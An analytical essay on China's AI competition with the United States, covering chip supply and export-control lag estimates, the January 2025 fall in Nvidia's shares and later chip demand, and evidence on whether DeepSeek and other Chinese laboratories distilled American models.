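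In SemiAnalysis's *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) are fairly optimistic about the partnership. They expect DeepSeek to run mainly on Huawei's technology by 2028 or even 2027. They write that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs", while Huawei has no leading laboratory to prove its chips. They also describe signs of manufacturing trouble, with only a fraction of Huawei's dies and memory stacks meeting the intended specification. As a result, Huawei sells many versions of the same chip and pairs weaker memory with weaker processors.

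Quantity is the larger problem. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, was running at 98% of capacity in November 2026, and buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips, according to an analyst quoted by Kok and colleagues. Aschenbrenner's June 2024 chapter had correctly named quantity as the weak point in his case that China could supply itself.

By December 2026, better methods and Chinese chips had kept DeepSeek competitive, but they had not replaced Nvidia's chips or relieved the shortage that DeepSeek had complained of, on and off, for more than two years.

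### How long a lag the controls could produce

The research firm Rhodium Group published *Recursive Self-Denial*, by Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds, on 2 December 2026. The paper estimates the gap between the compute installed in the United States and all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad. It compares two scenarios. In the first, Washington bargains with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent from American cloud providers. In the second, Washington enforces strict controls on renting, smuggling and the H200.

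Those ratios become more meaningful when converted into time. CSIS cites estimates by Epoch AI that better methods make compute three times as productive each year, and that the computing resources behind AI grow 4.6-fold a year. Together they give 3 × 4.6 = 13.8. If both countries grow at that rate, a country with a sixth of the other's compute will reach a given level of ability once its own effective compute has grown sixfold. In general,

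lag in months = 12 × ln(gap) ÷ ln(13.8)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The last column below applies this formula to Rhodium Group's ratios.

| Policy | Year | Chinese chip production | Compute gap | Implied lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 2027 | Not specified | 7 times | 9 months |
| Bargaining | 2030 | Disappoints | 5 times | 7 months |
| Bargaining | 2030 | Succeeds | 3 times | 5 months |
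| Strict controls | 2027 | Not specified | 12 times | 11 months |
| Strict controls | 2030 | Disappoints | 17 times | 13 months |
| Strict controls | 2030 | Succeeds | 5 times | 7 months |

Strict controls would double the compute gap in 2027 from sixfold to twelvefold. Under the formula, this would lengthen the lag by about three months, from eight to eleven. CAISI also measured a lag of about eight months in the spring of 2026, though the agreement may be a coincidence. The formula treats a whole country's compute as if it belonged to one laboratory, and it leaves out anything that Chinese companies learn from American models. The result is also sensitive to how fast effective compute grows. If it grew only fourfold a year, each doubling of the gap would add six months instead of three.

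In the table, the 2030 gap under strict controls ranges from 5 to 17 times, depending on how quickly China increases its chip production. Jensen Huang and others argue that tighter controls would speed up that increase. If they are entirely right, the comparison is between strict controls with fast growth in Chinese production and bargaining with slow growth. Rhodium Group's 2030 gap is five times in both cases, so strict controls would widen the gap for only a few years. If Chinese production depends mostly on other things, such as access to foreign chipmaking machines, strict controls keep the gap wider throughout.

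Whether a lead of a few months is worth the lost sales and the friction with Beijing depends on how much such a lead matters. Rhodium Group presents this as a dispute about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. Anthropic and many supporters of tight controls think recursive self-improvement could turn a lead of months into a decisive one. Huang treats it as another step in ordinary progress. Rhodium thinks a fully automatic version is not yet possible but may be near.

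### How Amodei's predictions turned out

Amodei's essay contains several forecasts that one can check nearly two years later.

| Forecast of January 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Several companies can make good reasoning models, but only briefly | Wrong |
| The chip gap will grow greatly with the next clusters, because of the controls | Probably right about the gap; the controls are only part of the cause |
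| Chinese chips will not compete with American ones any time soon | Right so far |
| AI better than almost everyone at almost everything is most likely in 2026–2027, and access to millions of chips decides who has it | Undecided |

The forecast about reasoning models clearly failed. Amodei told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that three to five American companies and one Chinese company, DeepSeek, could make models at or near the frontier, and that DeepSeek would need many more chips to stay there. By late 2026 China had several such companies. Amodei had expected the cost of the reasoning stage to rise out of reach for most of them. It may have stayed within reach partly because they could rent so many chips abroad. If so, he misjudged how well the United States would enforce the controls, and the failed forecast doesn't refute the idea that leading models need a great deal of compute.

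His forecast about the chip gap is harder to score. He compared DeepSeek with individual American companies and put the gap at two or three times in early 2025, while Rhodium Group compares whole countries and puts it at six or seven times in 2027. Still, a national gap of that size, together with DeepSeek's year-long wait for chips, suggests he was right about the direction. He was too confident about the cause, since Beijing turned away H200s that Washington was willing to sell.

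China at the end of 2026 does not fit either of the two futures neatly. If one million H100-equivalents abroad are about 30% of what Chinese companies can use, the total is a little over three million. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different analysts. It does mean that China as a whole has the "millions of chips" that Amodei thought would make the world bipolar. But many companies share them, a large part is in other countries, and the United States has several times more.

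The November rule could change this quickly. The 90 days it gives existing data centres end in mid-February 2027. If the Commerce Department then refuses most licences, Chinese laboratories will have to train their next models on chips inside China, and those models will be a much better test of the chip claim than R1 was.

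## What the fall in Nvidia's shares said about demand for chips

On 27 January 2025, a week after R1 came out, Nvidia's shares fell 17% to $118.58, and the company lost about $589 billion in market value. No company had ever lost so much in a day, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. The previous record was Nvidia's own loss of $279 billion in September 2024.

The pattern of losses suggests investors feared that AI companies would buy fewer chips. Nvidia's sales instead rose over the next two years. Some analysts read the fall more broadly, as a sign of Chinese power. Kathleen Brooks of the trading firm XTB said in Fortune's *DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies* (2025) that American "tech dominance is being challenged by China".

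### Which shares fell

The table combines figures from Taboga, NBC DFW, Hansen and Alpert's *AI Stock Rout* (2025), and Understanding AI's *I don’t believe DeepSeek crashed Nvidia’s stock*.

| Company or index | Business | Change on 27 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Vistra | Electricity | −28% |
| Constellation Energy | Electricity, largely nuclear | −20.8% |
| Nvidia | AI chips | −17.0% |
| Broadcom | Chips | −17% |
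| Oracle | Software and data centres | −14% |
| TSMC | Manufactures Nvidia's chips | −12% |
| SOX index | Semiconductor companies | −9.1% |
| Alphabet | Google's parent; builds AI models | −4.2% |
| Microsoft | Cloud computing; OpenAI's partner | −2.1% |
| S&P 500 index | Large American companies | −1.5% |
| Meta | Social media; builds AI models | +1.9% |
| Apple | Phones and computers | +3.3% |

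The SOX index had not had a worse day since 2020, and Fortune (2025) quoted a market watcher who had never seen so wide a gap between chip shares and the rest of technology. Vistra and Constellation do not compete with DeepSeek at all. Their shares had risen because data centres need so much electricity, and they fell when investors began to expect fewer data centres. Alphabet and Meta, which do compete with DeepSeek, got off lightly. If investors had mainly feared a Chinese rival, the owners of American models should have done worst. (OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares, so there is no price to show what investors thought of them.)

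The event study *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025) supports the same conclusion. It identified likely users of AI by counting how often American companies had mentioned generative AI on earnings calls in 2023 and 2024. It then measured abnormal returns, the part of a share's movement that general market factors do not explain, from R1's release to 28 January. Likely users gained 1.2% relative to other companies, while AI developers and their hardware suppliers lost 4.6%. The gain for the 733 likely users was worth about $200 billion, roughly a third of what Nvidia lost in a day.

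The gain was larger among companies that were short of money or worried about sending confidential data to an outside AI provider. Both kinds of company would benefit from a cheap model they could run themselves. However, this is one event, and the share prices of companies that talk about AI tend to move together, so chance could produce a 1.2% gap more easily than if they moved independently. Still, Zhao found no such gap in the days before R1's release, or when sorting companies by how often they mentioned tariffs.

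Investors who sold Nvidia were betting that the world would buy fewer chips than expected. They would have had the same reason to sell if an American laboratory had published V3's costs, so the fall cannot by itself vindicate a warning about Chinese power. If the sellers were right, their bet also weakens two of the warnings from 2024. Aschenbrenner expected a trillion-dollar cluster, and the case for withholding chips from China assumes that the most capable AI needs a great many of them.

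### Why the fall came a week late

DeepSeek released R1 on a day when American exchanges were closed for a holiday, so investors had four trading days that week to react. They had already had a month to react to V3 and its training cost of under $6 million. Yet in the week after R1's release, Nvidia overtook Apple as the world's most valuable listed company.

One explanation is that few investors were paying attention. Surface Area's *DeepSeek Flew Under the Radar* attributes this to thin press coverage and herd behaviour. On 22 January the Bloomberg podcaster Joe Weisenthal asked publicly whether DeepSeek ought to change the valuation of AI companies and their suppliers. His question contained the whole argument for selling, but it had no immediate effect, and Bloomberg did not put DeepSeek in another headline for five days. Stratechery, a technology newsletter, wrote that DeepSeek had been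 a big story in the industry since the holidays, but that Wall Street began to reckon with it only in the week of the fall.

Over the weekend the DeepSeek app reached the top of Apple's American store, and a 12,000-word essay by the blogger Jeffrey Emanuel, which made the case for betting against Nvidia, spread among investors. Emanuel had posted it on 24 or 25 January (accounts differ). Slashdot's *One Blogger Helped Spark NVIDIA's $600B Stock Collapse* says that 35 people read it the next day, before two well-known investors shared it with more than four million followers between them. Axios' *The new AI trade emerging after DeepSeek shock* (2025) points out that DeepSeek was only part of the essay's argument. Some of the selling may therefore have reflected older doubts about Nvidia.

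The journalist Timothy B. Lee, writing in Understanding AI, doubted that DeepSeek had caused the fall. He could not see why Wall Street would take a week to react, or why DeepSeek's success with Nvidia's chips should be bad for Nvidia. He suspected that someone had tipped off traders about President Trump's plan for tariffs on Taiwanese chips, which Trump announced later that day. Lee said he could not prove this, but noted that Nvidia's and TSMC's shares did not fall again after the announcement.

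The other price movements count against his theory. TSMC also makes the processors in Apple's phones, yet Apple's shares rose. A tariff on Taiwanese chips also doesn't explain well why an American electricity company lost over a quarter of its value. Lack of attention to R1 is a better explanation for the market's delayed reaction. In Zhao's data, Google searches for DeepSeek peaked on 28 January, and *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) reports that specialists noticed R1 at once, while the wider public noticed it later.

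The delay also limits what anyone can learn from the fall. Investors were reacting to costs and test scores that DeepSeek had already published, and there is no sign that they knew anything more.

### When cheaper AI needs more chips

The sellers seem to have reasoned that if a good model takes far fewer chips to train, AI companies will buy fewer chips. Analysts at the investment bank Cantor described the mood as "great angst as to the impact for compute demand". They thought the fear was wrong and recommended buying Nvidia.

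Their view relies on the Jevons paradox, named after the English economist William Stanley Jevons. He observed in 1865 that as better steam engines got more work out of each ton of coal, Britain burned more of it, because cheaper steam power was worth using for more things. As DeepSeek's fame spread, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, cited the paradox and predicted that the use of AI would "skyrocket" as it became cheaper.

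The paradox holds only if use grows by a larger factor than cost falls:

new spending = old spending × (growth in use ÷ fall in cost)

Suppose a company pays $1 for each task it gives an AI model and runs a million tasks a month. If the cost falls to 25 cents and the company then runs six million tasks, its monthly spending rises from $1 million to $1.5 million. If it runs only three million, its spending falls to $750,000. At four million, its spending stays the same. If the cost fell because each task needs a quarter of the chip time, the company's use of chips changes in the same proportion as its spending.

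Economists summarise this as the price elasticity of demand, which for large changes one can calculate as

elasticity = ln(growth in use) ÷ ln(fall in cost)

If the price falls fourfold, a sixfold rise in use gives an elasticity of ln(6) ÷ ln(4), or about 1.29, and a threefold rise gives about 0.79. Spending rises when the elasticity is above 1.

Nobody knew in January 2025 whether demand for AI met this condition. Lee thought it did, because companies like Intel had grown for decades while the cost of computing collapsed. He added that reasoning models give better answers when they write more, so people would spend some of the savings on longer answers. The Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons* (2025) pointed out that not every good behaves like Victorian coal, and called the idea that demand would rise by enough "at best, questionable". It also noted that the idea suited Nadella and other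 technology executives, whose companies' share prices depended on it.

There were two further reasons to doubt that chip sales would fall, neither of which depends on the paradox. Amodei, who found the market's reaction baffling, expected developers to put their savings into training better models. Brian Colello of the research firm Morningstar believed that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply. If he was right, some customers could drop out without reducing sales.

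Colello kept his estimate of Nvidia's value at $130 a share. The price had been about $143 on the Friday before the fall, so by his estimate the shares went from 10% overvalued to 9% undervalued in one trading day. Part of the fall may have corrected an inflated price. The shares had risen 239% in 2023 and 171% in 2024, to about nine times their price at the start of 2023.

### What Nvidia sold afterwards

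Nvidia's revenue nearly tripled between the quarter in which DeepSeek released R1 and the quarter that ended in October 2026. The figures below come from Nvidia's reports and from Taboga, except the first and third, which are calculated from growth rates.

| Quarter ending | Nvidia's revenue |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | About $39 billion |
| April 2025 | $44 billion |
| July 2025 | About $47 billion |
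| October 2025 | $57.0 billion |
| January 2026 | $68.1 billion |
| April 2026 | $82 billion |
| July 2026 | $96.2 billion |
| October 2026 | $115.8 billion |

Data centres supplied about 93% of Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), and the company forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the following quarter. It did not have to cut prices to keep its customers, and still had about 75 cents of every dollar of revenue left after production costs. Direct sales to China can have contributed little to the recent growth, since Nvidia's forecast in early 2026 assumed no revenue from AI chips for data centres there.

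Nvidia's largest customers did not cut their budgets either. Four days after R1's release, Meta announced that it would raise its capital spending by about half, to as much as $65 billion. A year later, analysts expected Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet to spend a combined $475 billion or so in 2026, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. By then Nvidia's shares were 58% above their level after the fall.

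The use of AI models grew much faster than chip sales. Taboga estimates that traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to many companies' models, rose from 0.53 trillion tokens a week in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026, about 110 times as much. The share going to the closed models of the four leading American developers fell from 64% to 23%, but their volume still grew almost fortyfold. OpenRouter is only one marketplace, and some of this growth came from OpenRouter becoming more popular, so these figures cannot be used to calculate the elasticity in the formula above.

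Taboga calls the outcome the "Jevons paradox in practice". The figures are consistent with that, but they do not establish that cheaper models caused the extra chip sales. AI also became far more capable in those two years, and companies might have bought as many chips for that reason alone. Tufts University's *What We've Learned from the DeepSeek AI Shock, a Year Later* stresses this second cause, arguing that reasoning takes a lot of processing and that developers added it to ever larger training runs instead of replacing them. It also cites DeepSeek's December 2025 paper on V3.2, which attributed part of the company's gap with closed models to using less compute in training.

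The prediction that cheaper AI would soon reduce chip sales was wrong. A year later, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called the fall in Nvidia's shares a "massive overreaction". That is a little harsh, because a share price reflects many possible futures. Suppose investors came to see a one-in-three chance that Nvidia was worth only half as much as they had thought. That would justify a fall of about 17%, even if they still thought it more likely that nothing had changed. The sales figures show that the bad outcome did not happen, but one in three could still have been a reasonable estimate at the time. Some investors still worry that the industry is building too many data centres, in which case part of the demand behind those sales will prove temporary.

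### The reaction to Kimi K3

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 is a useful comparison because K3 was at least as strong a sign of Chinese progress as R1 but was not especially cheap. Taboga compares share prices across the two events, using the closing prices of 24 and 27 January 2025 for R1 (one trading day apart) and of 15 and 17 July 2026 for K3 (two trading days apart).

| Company or index | R1 | Kimi K3 |
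|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | Not listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | Not listed | −35.1% |

The broad American indices fell by almost the same amount both times. Suppliers of computing lost the most in 2025, while the biggest losses in 2026 were at two other Chinese laboratories, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.AI), which had the best open-weight model until K3 appeared.

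Taboga's explanation is that the two releases had different economic implications. R1 came with a claim that a company could make and run a strong model cheaply, so investors lowered their estimates of future chip sales. K3 came with no such claim. Running Artificial Analysis's full set of tests cost 29% less on K3 than on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas R1's prices had been about a twenty-seventh of o1's. K3 was another good model at roughly the market price, which mainly hurts companies that sell similar models and little else. Alibaba also makes open-weight models, but it has a cloud business and an online shop, and its shares barely moved.

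If Taboga is right, investors treated a strong Chinese model as a disaster for Nvidia only if it was also cheap. That supports the view that the 2025 fall was about demand for chips. But he warns that his figures are descriptive and do not isolate the effect of either release. Both periods overlapped with an earnings season, and in July 2026 semiconductor shares were also falling generally while the war between the United States and Iran escalated again. Such events could have added to the effect of K3's release or hidden some of it, so its true effect could have been larger or smaller than the falls in share prices.

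The comparison has other weaknesses. MiniMax and Zhipu had no listed shares in January 2025, so nobody can say whether R1 would have hurt them as badly. Investors may also have kept their Nvidia shares in 2026 partly because they remembered how quickly the price had recovered after R1. Within days of releasing K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because it could not serve them all, which gave investors direct evidence that a strong Chinese model could add to demand for computing.

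## Whether R1 was copied from American models

Investors sold Nvidia shares because DeepSeek seemed to have built a strong model cheaply. Two days later, on 29 January 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was investigating whether DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. If it did, some of R1's ability comes from work that OpenAI paid for, and R1 is weaker evidence of what a Chinese laboratory can do by itself.

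No public evidence settles whether R1 was copied from American models. R1's skill at reasoning probably came from DeepSeek's own training, although its base model had been trained on text that OpenAI's models generated. The evidence that DeepSeek distilled American models is much stronger for the period after R1 than for R1 itself.

### Four kinds of copying

A company can take from a rival's AI work in four ways:

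- by using research that the rival has published;
- by training on web pages that happen to contain text from the rival's models;
- by deliberately distilling the rival's models, against its terms of use;
- by stealing model weights or trade secrets.

DeepSeek used a lot of published research, which is ordinary science. Group relative policy optimization, the algorithm behind R1, simplifies one that John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2017. DeepSeek developed the simplification itself, and *DeepSeek-R1* credits team member Junxiao Song with proposing it.

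Web text from other companies' models is hard for anyone to avoid, because people have been posting ChatGPT's answers online since late 2022.

Deliberate distillation takes more effort. A company sends a rival's model many questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model to make those answers more probable. It can also use the rival's model to grade its own model's work or write new practice problems. Laboratories routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, as DeepSeek did with R1, but the dispute is about distilling a competitor's model when the competitor's terms forbid it.

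The warnings of 2024 were mainly about theft. Aschenbrenner expected spies to take the algorithms, or at worst the weights. *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood 2026), testimony to Congress from a think tank aligned with President Trump, describes one such theft. In 2022 and 2023, Linwei Ding, then a Google engineer, took more than two thousand pages about the company's AI work. A federal jury convicted him of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets in January 2026. But Mahmood does not connect Ding with DeepSeek. OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of distillation, which Aschenbrenner's chapter never mentioned.

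### What OpenAI alleged

In 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's programming interface, according to Just Security, an online journal of law and policy. This observation matters more than most later ones because it predates R1's release, but it does not establish what the data contained or whether DeepSeek trained on it.

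OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after R1 came out, and it and its partner Microsoft began investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained data without permission. According to the Taipei Times, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had "distilled the knowledge out of OpenAI's models". In April 2025 the US House select committee on China concluded it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation to create R1.

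In a memo sent to that committee on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories. According to Seetharaman and Arámburo, who saw the memo for Reuters, OpenAI's main evidence was that it had observed accounts "associated with DeepSeek employees" reaching its models through intermediaries, which hid where the requests came from. OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically for distillation. Neither DeepSeek nor its parent company immediately responded to Reuters.

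OpenAI is well placed to know this because it can see how accounts use its models. But the memo describes OpenAI's conclusions, which outsiders cannot check without the underlying records. The memo is also mostly about later conduct, since Taipei Times describes the accusation as being about training the next generation of R1. If DeepSeek employees were collecting outputs in 2025, it is easier to believe they did so in 2024, but this is still a guess.

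Politicians have been less careful. The committee's chair, John Moolenaar, responded to the memo by saying that Chinese companies had "ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek", though his committee had called this only highly likely ten months earlier.

Mahmood also treats the matter as settled, citing DeepSeek's own paper. He writes that DeepSeek's researchers probably used a few accounts to create a few thousand samples. The paper does describe a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, but it contains no admission that they were copied from American models. It says that R1-Zero generated the originals, and that V3 and human annotators then polished them.

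### DeepSeek's denial

DeepSeek gave its fullest answer in September 2025, when *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. They also added details about the training data in response to the referees' comments.

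DeepSeek's researchers say in the paper that they trained V3-Base only on web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. They concede that some of the pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", from which the base model may have picked up knowledge indirectly. They say they "did not intentionally include" synthetic data from OpenAI in the cooldown, the final stage of this training, when developers usually use their best text.

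The statement about web pages and e-books covers only the base model, and the one to the referees covers only examples of reasoning. DeepSeek also trained R1 on about 200,000 samples of other kinds, such as writing and translation, and took some of these from the data it had used to turn V3 into an assistant. Both statements could be true even if OpenAI's models wrote part of that material. DeepSeek might not even have known. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes the company as saying that it licenses datasets from outside suppliers, and a supplier might have used ChatGPT to write them.

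DeepSeek has not published its training data, so outsiders cannot check whether R1 was copied from American models. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* criticized the disclosure as opaque even after peer review. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, was more satisfied and called DeepSeek's rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". That is fair, but AI companies usually publish little about their data, so the standard of comparison is low.

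### What R1-Zero shows, and what it cannot show

DeepSeek's best defence is R1-Zero, the experimental model that learned to reason from rewards for correct final answers. This training included no worked solutions to imitate, so it did not expose R1-Zero to another model's reasoning. DeepSeek did not need a rival's model to mark the answers either. For contest programming, its own older model, V2.5, wrote the programs that generated test cases.

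The most obvious model to copy was o1, but OpenAI hid the model's intermediate reasoning steps from users, so DeepSeek could not simply have collected thousands of examples of them.

Any examples copied from American models would have entered during the stages that DeepSeek added to R1-Zero's training to make R1. Those stages did little for mathematics, and on the 2024 Chinese olympiad R1 scored 78.8%, below R1-Zero's 88.1%. But they raised the score on Aider-Polyglot, a test of editing code in several languages, from 12.2% to 53.3%, and made R1 much better at conversation and following instructions. If DeepSeek did use OpenAI's outputs, they are a poor explanation for R1's mathematical ability, but most likely helped to make it a better assistant.

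This argument relies on DeepSeek's description of how it trained R1-Zero. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who refereed the paper, could not be completely sure that R1 had not learned from OpenAI's examples, but he thought other labs' attempts to replicate the recipe showed it was probably good enough without those examples. Replication makes DeepSeek's account credible by showing that the method works, though DeepSeek could still have used other methods as well.

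R1-Zero says much less about the base model. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati explains that DeepSeek needed "a decent guesser" to start from. The model made 16 attempts at each problem, and training had no success to reinforce unless at least one was correct. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

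chance of at least one correct answer in 16 = 1 − (1 − p)^16

| Chance of solving the problem on one attempt | Chance of at least one success in 16 |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 15.6% | 93% |

R1-Zero started out averaging 15.6% on the AIME mathematics exam, though some problems were surely much harder for it than others. A base model that solved only one problem in a thousand would have learned from very few of its attempts. If text from OpenAI's models improved V3-Base's guesses even modestly, it could have made the later training much more productive.

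Nobody outside DeepSeek can say how large this effect was. Measuring it directly would mean removing model-written pages from the training text, training V3-Base again, and repeating the R1-Zero experiment, which would cost millions of dollars and require DeepSeek's data. Most other language models learn from the same web, so accidental exposure to ChatGPT's answers does not set V3 apart from its competitors.

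### Looking for a teacher in a model's answers

Because R1 and V3 are open-weight models, anyone can test them for signs of distillation, which is training on another model's outputs. The simplest test is to ask a model what it is. TechCrunch reported the day after V3's release that it often identified itself as ChatGPT, and Mahmood takes this as a sign of how much distillation DeepSeek had done.

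A model calling itself ChatGPT is weak evidence that it was trained on ChatGPT's answers. The web contains many conversations in which a chatbot introduces itself as ChatGPT, and DeepSeek's model could have learned to do the same from those pages even if DeepSeek had never sent OpenAI a question. A company that had distilled ChatGPT heavily could also delete the name from its training data, so a model that doesn't use the name may still have been trained on ChatGPT's answers.

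A second method compares the word choice, sentence patterns and layout of two models' answers. A program can learn to recognise the writing of several known models and then identify which of them a new model most resembles. OpenAI's models are not the only suspected source. After DeepSeek updated R1 in 2025, some developers said it had been trained on output from Google's Gemini, according to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a hawkish Washington think tank.

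Two models can also resemble each other because they were trained on the same web pages or because their developers bought examples from the same supplier. And style is a poor guide to where an ability came from. A model could get its tone from ChatGPT and its mathematical ability from reinforcement learning, so even a strong resemblance in style would not show where R1 got the abilities that mattered.

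The providers' own records avoid some of these problems because they show who asked for what and how often, but they don't show what the customer did with the answers. A provider could investigate that by giving suspicious accounts answers with an unusual but harmless feature, then checking whether a model released later had the same feature. A positive result would be far better evidence of copying than a model giving the wrong name for itself.

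### The accusations of 2026

Eleven days after OpenAI's memo, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distil its Claude models. The figures below come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026); the shares are calculated from them.

| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Share of the total | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
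| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1% | Reasoning, grading, politically sensitive answers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 21% | Multi-step tasks, programming, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 79% | Programming and tool use |

Anthropic said it had identified each laboratory with "high confidence" from network addresses and other technical data, and had traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers. It gave more detail than OpenAI did about DeepSeek, but neither company published the underlying records. Anthropic also said that when it released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

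DeepSeek was by far the smallest user of the three, but its 150,000 exchanges are equal in number to nearly a fifth of the 800,000 or so samples in R1's main set of training examples. In some requests, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. So hiding a model's reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1, does not fully protect it, though a reconstruction may differ from the steps that produced the answer. Anthropic did not date DeepSeek's campaign or connect it with R1.

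Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote in a memo of 23 April that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. The memo named no companies (Defense One, 2026). A day later the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which reports this, argues for sanctions but concedes that the public record does not yet show how much any particular laboratory depends on distillation. It adds that the debate had so far relied on disclosures by the companies whose models were targeted.

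In September three American security agencies made the most direct accusation about R1. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026) states that DeepSeek had run organised distillation campaigns since at least late 2024 to train R1 and V3. The agencies named six Chinese companies and called distillation the "critical core" of how they develop models. They inferred its importance from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That inference is weak, because a company can collect a lot of data without depending on it.

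The agencies' list of models also doesn't match R1 well. DeepSeek supposedly distilled the twelve American models on it between late 2024 and mid-2025, but at least eight of them came out after R1. One is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, after that period had ended. The agencies may have had later updates of R1 and V3 in mind. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are on the list and were available in time, but neither is a reasoning model, and the list omits o1, which is.

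The agencies called DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it left out the cost of distilled data. But the fees for that data would have been small. If OpenAI's models had written all 800,000 samples, at an assumed 5,000 tokens each, the 4 billion tokens would have cost $240,000 at o1's price of $60 per million, or about 4% of the published figure. Distillation could have saved DeepSeek far more by letting it skip the experiments and failures that went into making the teacher model good.

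China's foreign ministry dismissed the accusations as smears and credited the country's progress to self-reliance. Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, points out that the ministry addressed none of the particulars, and that none of the companies was known to have done so either. DeepSeek had, however, already answered for R1, at least, in *Nature* a year earlier.

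### How far distillation can carry a laboratory

According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), Kratsios himself acknowledged in his memo that distilled models do not match the full abilities of the originals, though distillation lets foreign companies release products that seem comparable "on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost".

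There is a good technical reason to expect this on long tasks. A student model that learns from a stronger model's answers is trained mostly on good work, so it gets little practice in recovering from mistakes. This hardly matters on a short question, but on a task with hundreds of steps the student eventually makes a mistake, which puts it in a situation its examples did not cover and makes another mistake more likely.

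Even without that effect, small differences in reliability compound over many steps. As an invented example, suppose the teacher gets each step right 99.9% of the time and the student 99%, and a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of finishing is the chance of getting one step right, raised to the power of the number of steps.

| Number of steps | Teacher finishes | Student finishes |
|---|---|---|
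| 1 | 99.9% | 99% |
| 20 | 98% | 82% |
| 200 | 82% | 13% |

The two models would perform about equally on a short test but very differently on a long project. Kimi K3's results fit this pattern. It came close to the best American models on many tests but fell well short of them in the long simulated attack on a company network. This does not show that K3 was a copy, because a laboratory that was short of compute for training on long tasks might get the same result.

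A laboratory can also correct the weakness through reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, so that it learns from its own mistakes. DeepSeek had shown with R1-Zero that it could train a model this way. Anthropic says laboratories use Claude to produce tasks for reinforcement learning as well as answers to imitate. Distillation can therefore give a laboratory a better starting point without limiting the student to what the teacher can do.

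Timing limits how much a developer can gain from copying any one model. The White House accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable 5 to make K3, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Anthropic opened Fable 5 to general use on 9 June 2026, and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. Five weeks is long enough to collect Fable 5's answers and use them in the last stages of training, but Moonshot must have done most of the work on K3, a model of 2.8 trillion parameters, before 9 June.

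Two estimates put the overall benefit of distillation at several months. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, said in July 2026 that the United States was six to nine months ahead and would have been 12 to 18 months ahead without distillation. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports these figures without a method, and Anthropic had a reason to exaggerate the benefit because it was asking for tighter controls at the time. But DeepSeek's researchers thought in October that losing distillation completely could add three to six months to their lag, and they had little reason to exaggerate the benefit to themselves. Their estimate is also some of the best evidence that DeepSeek was relying on distillation by then.

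Z.AI delayed GLM-5.5 partly because defences against distillation had improved, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times. But on 23 November the company released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model of 750 billion parameters. It said a new design let GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size. If that is true, Z.AI could still make progress by improving its own methods.

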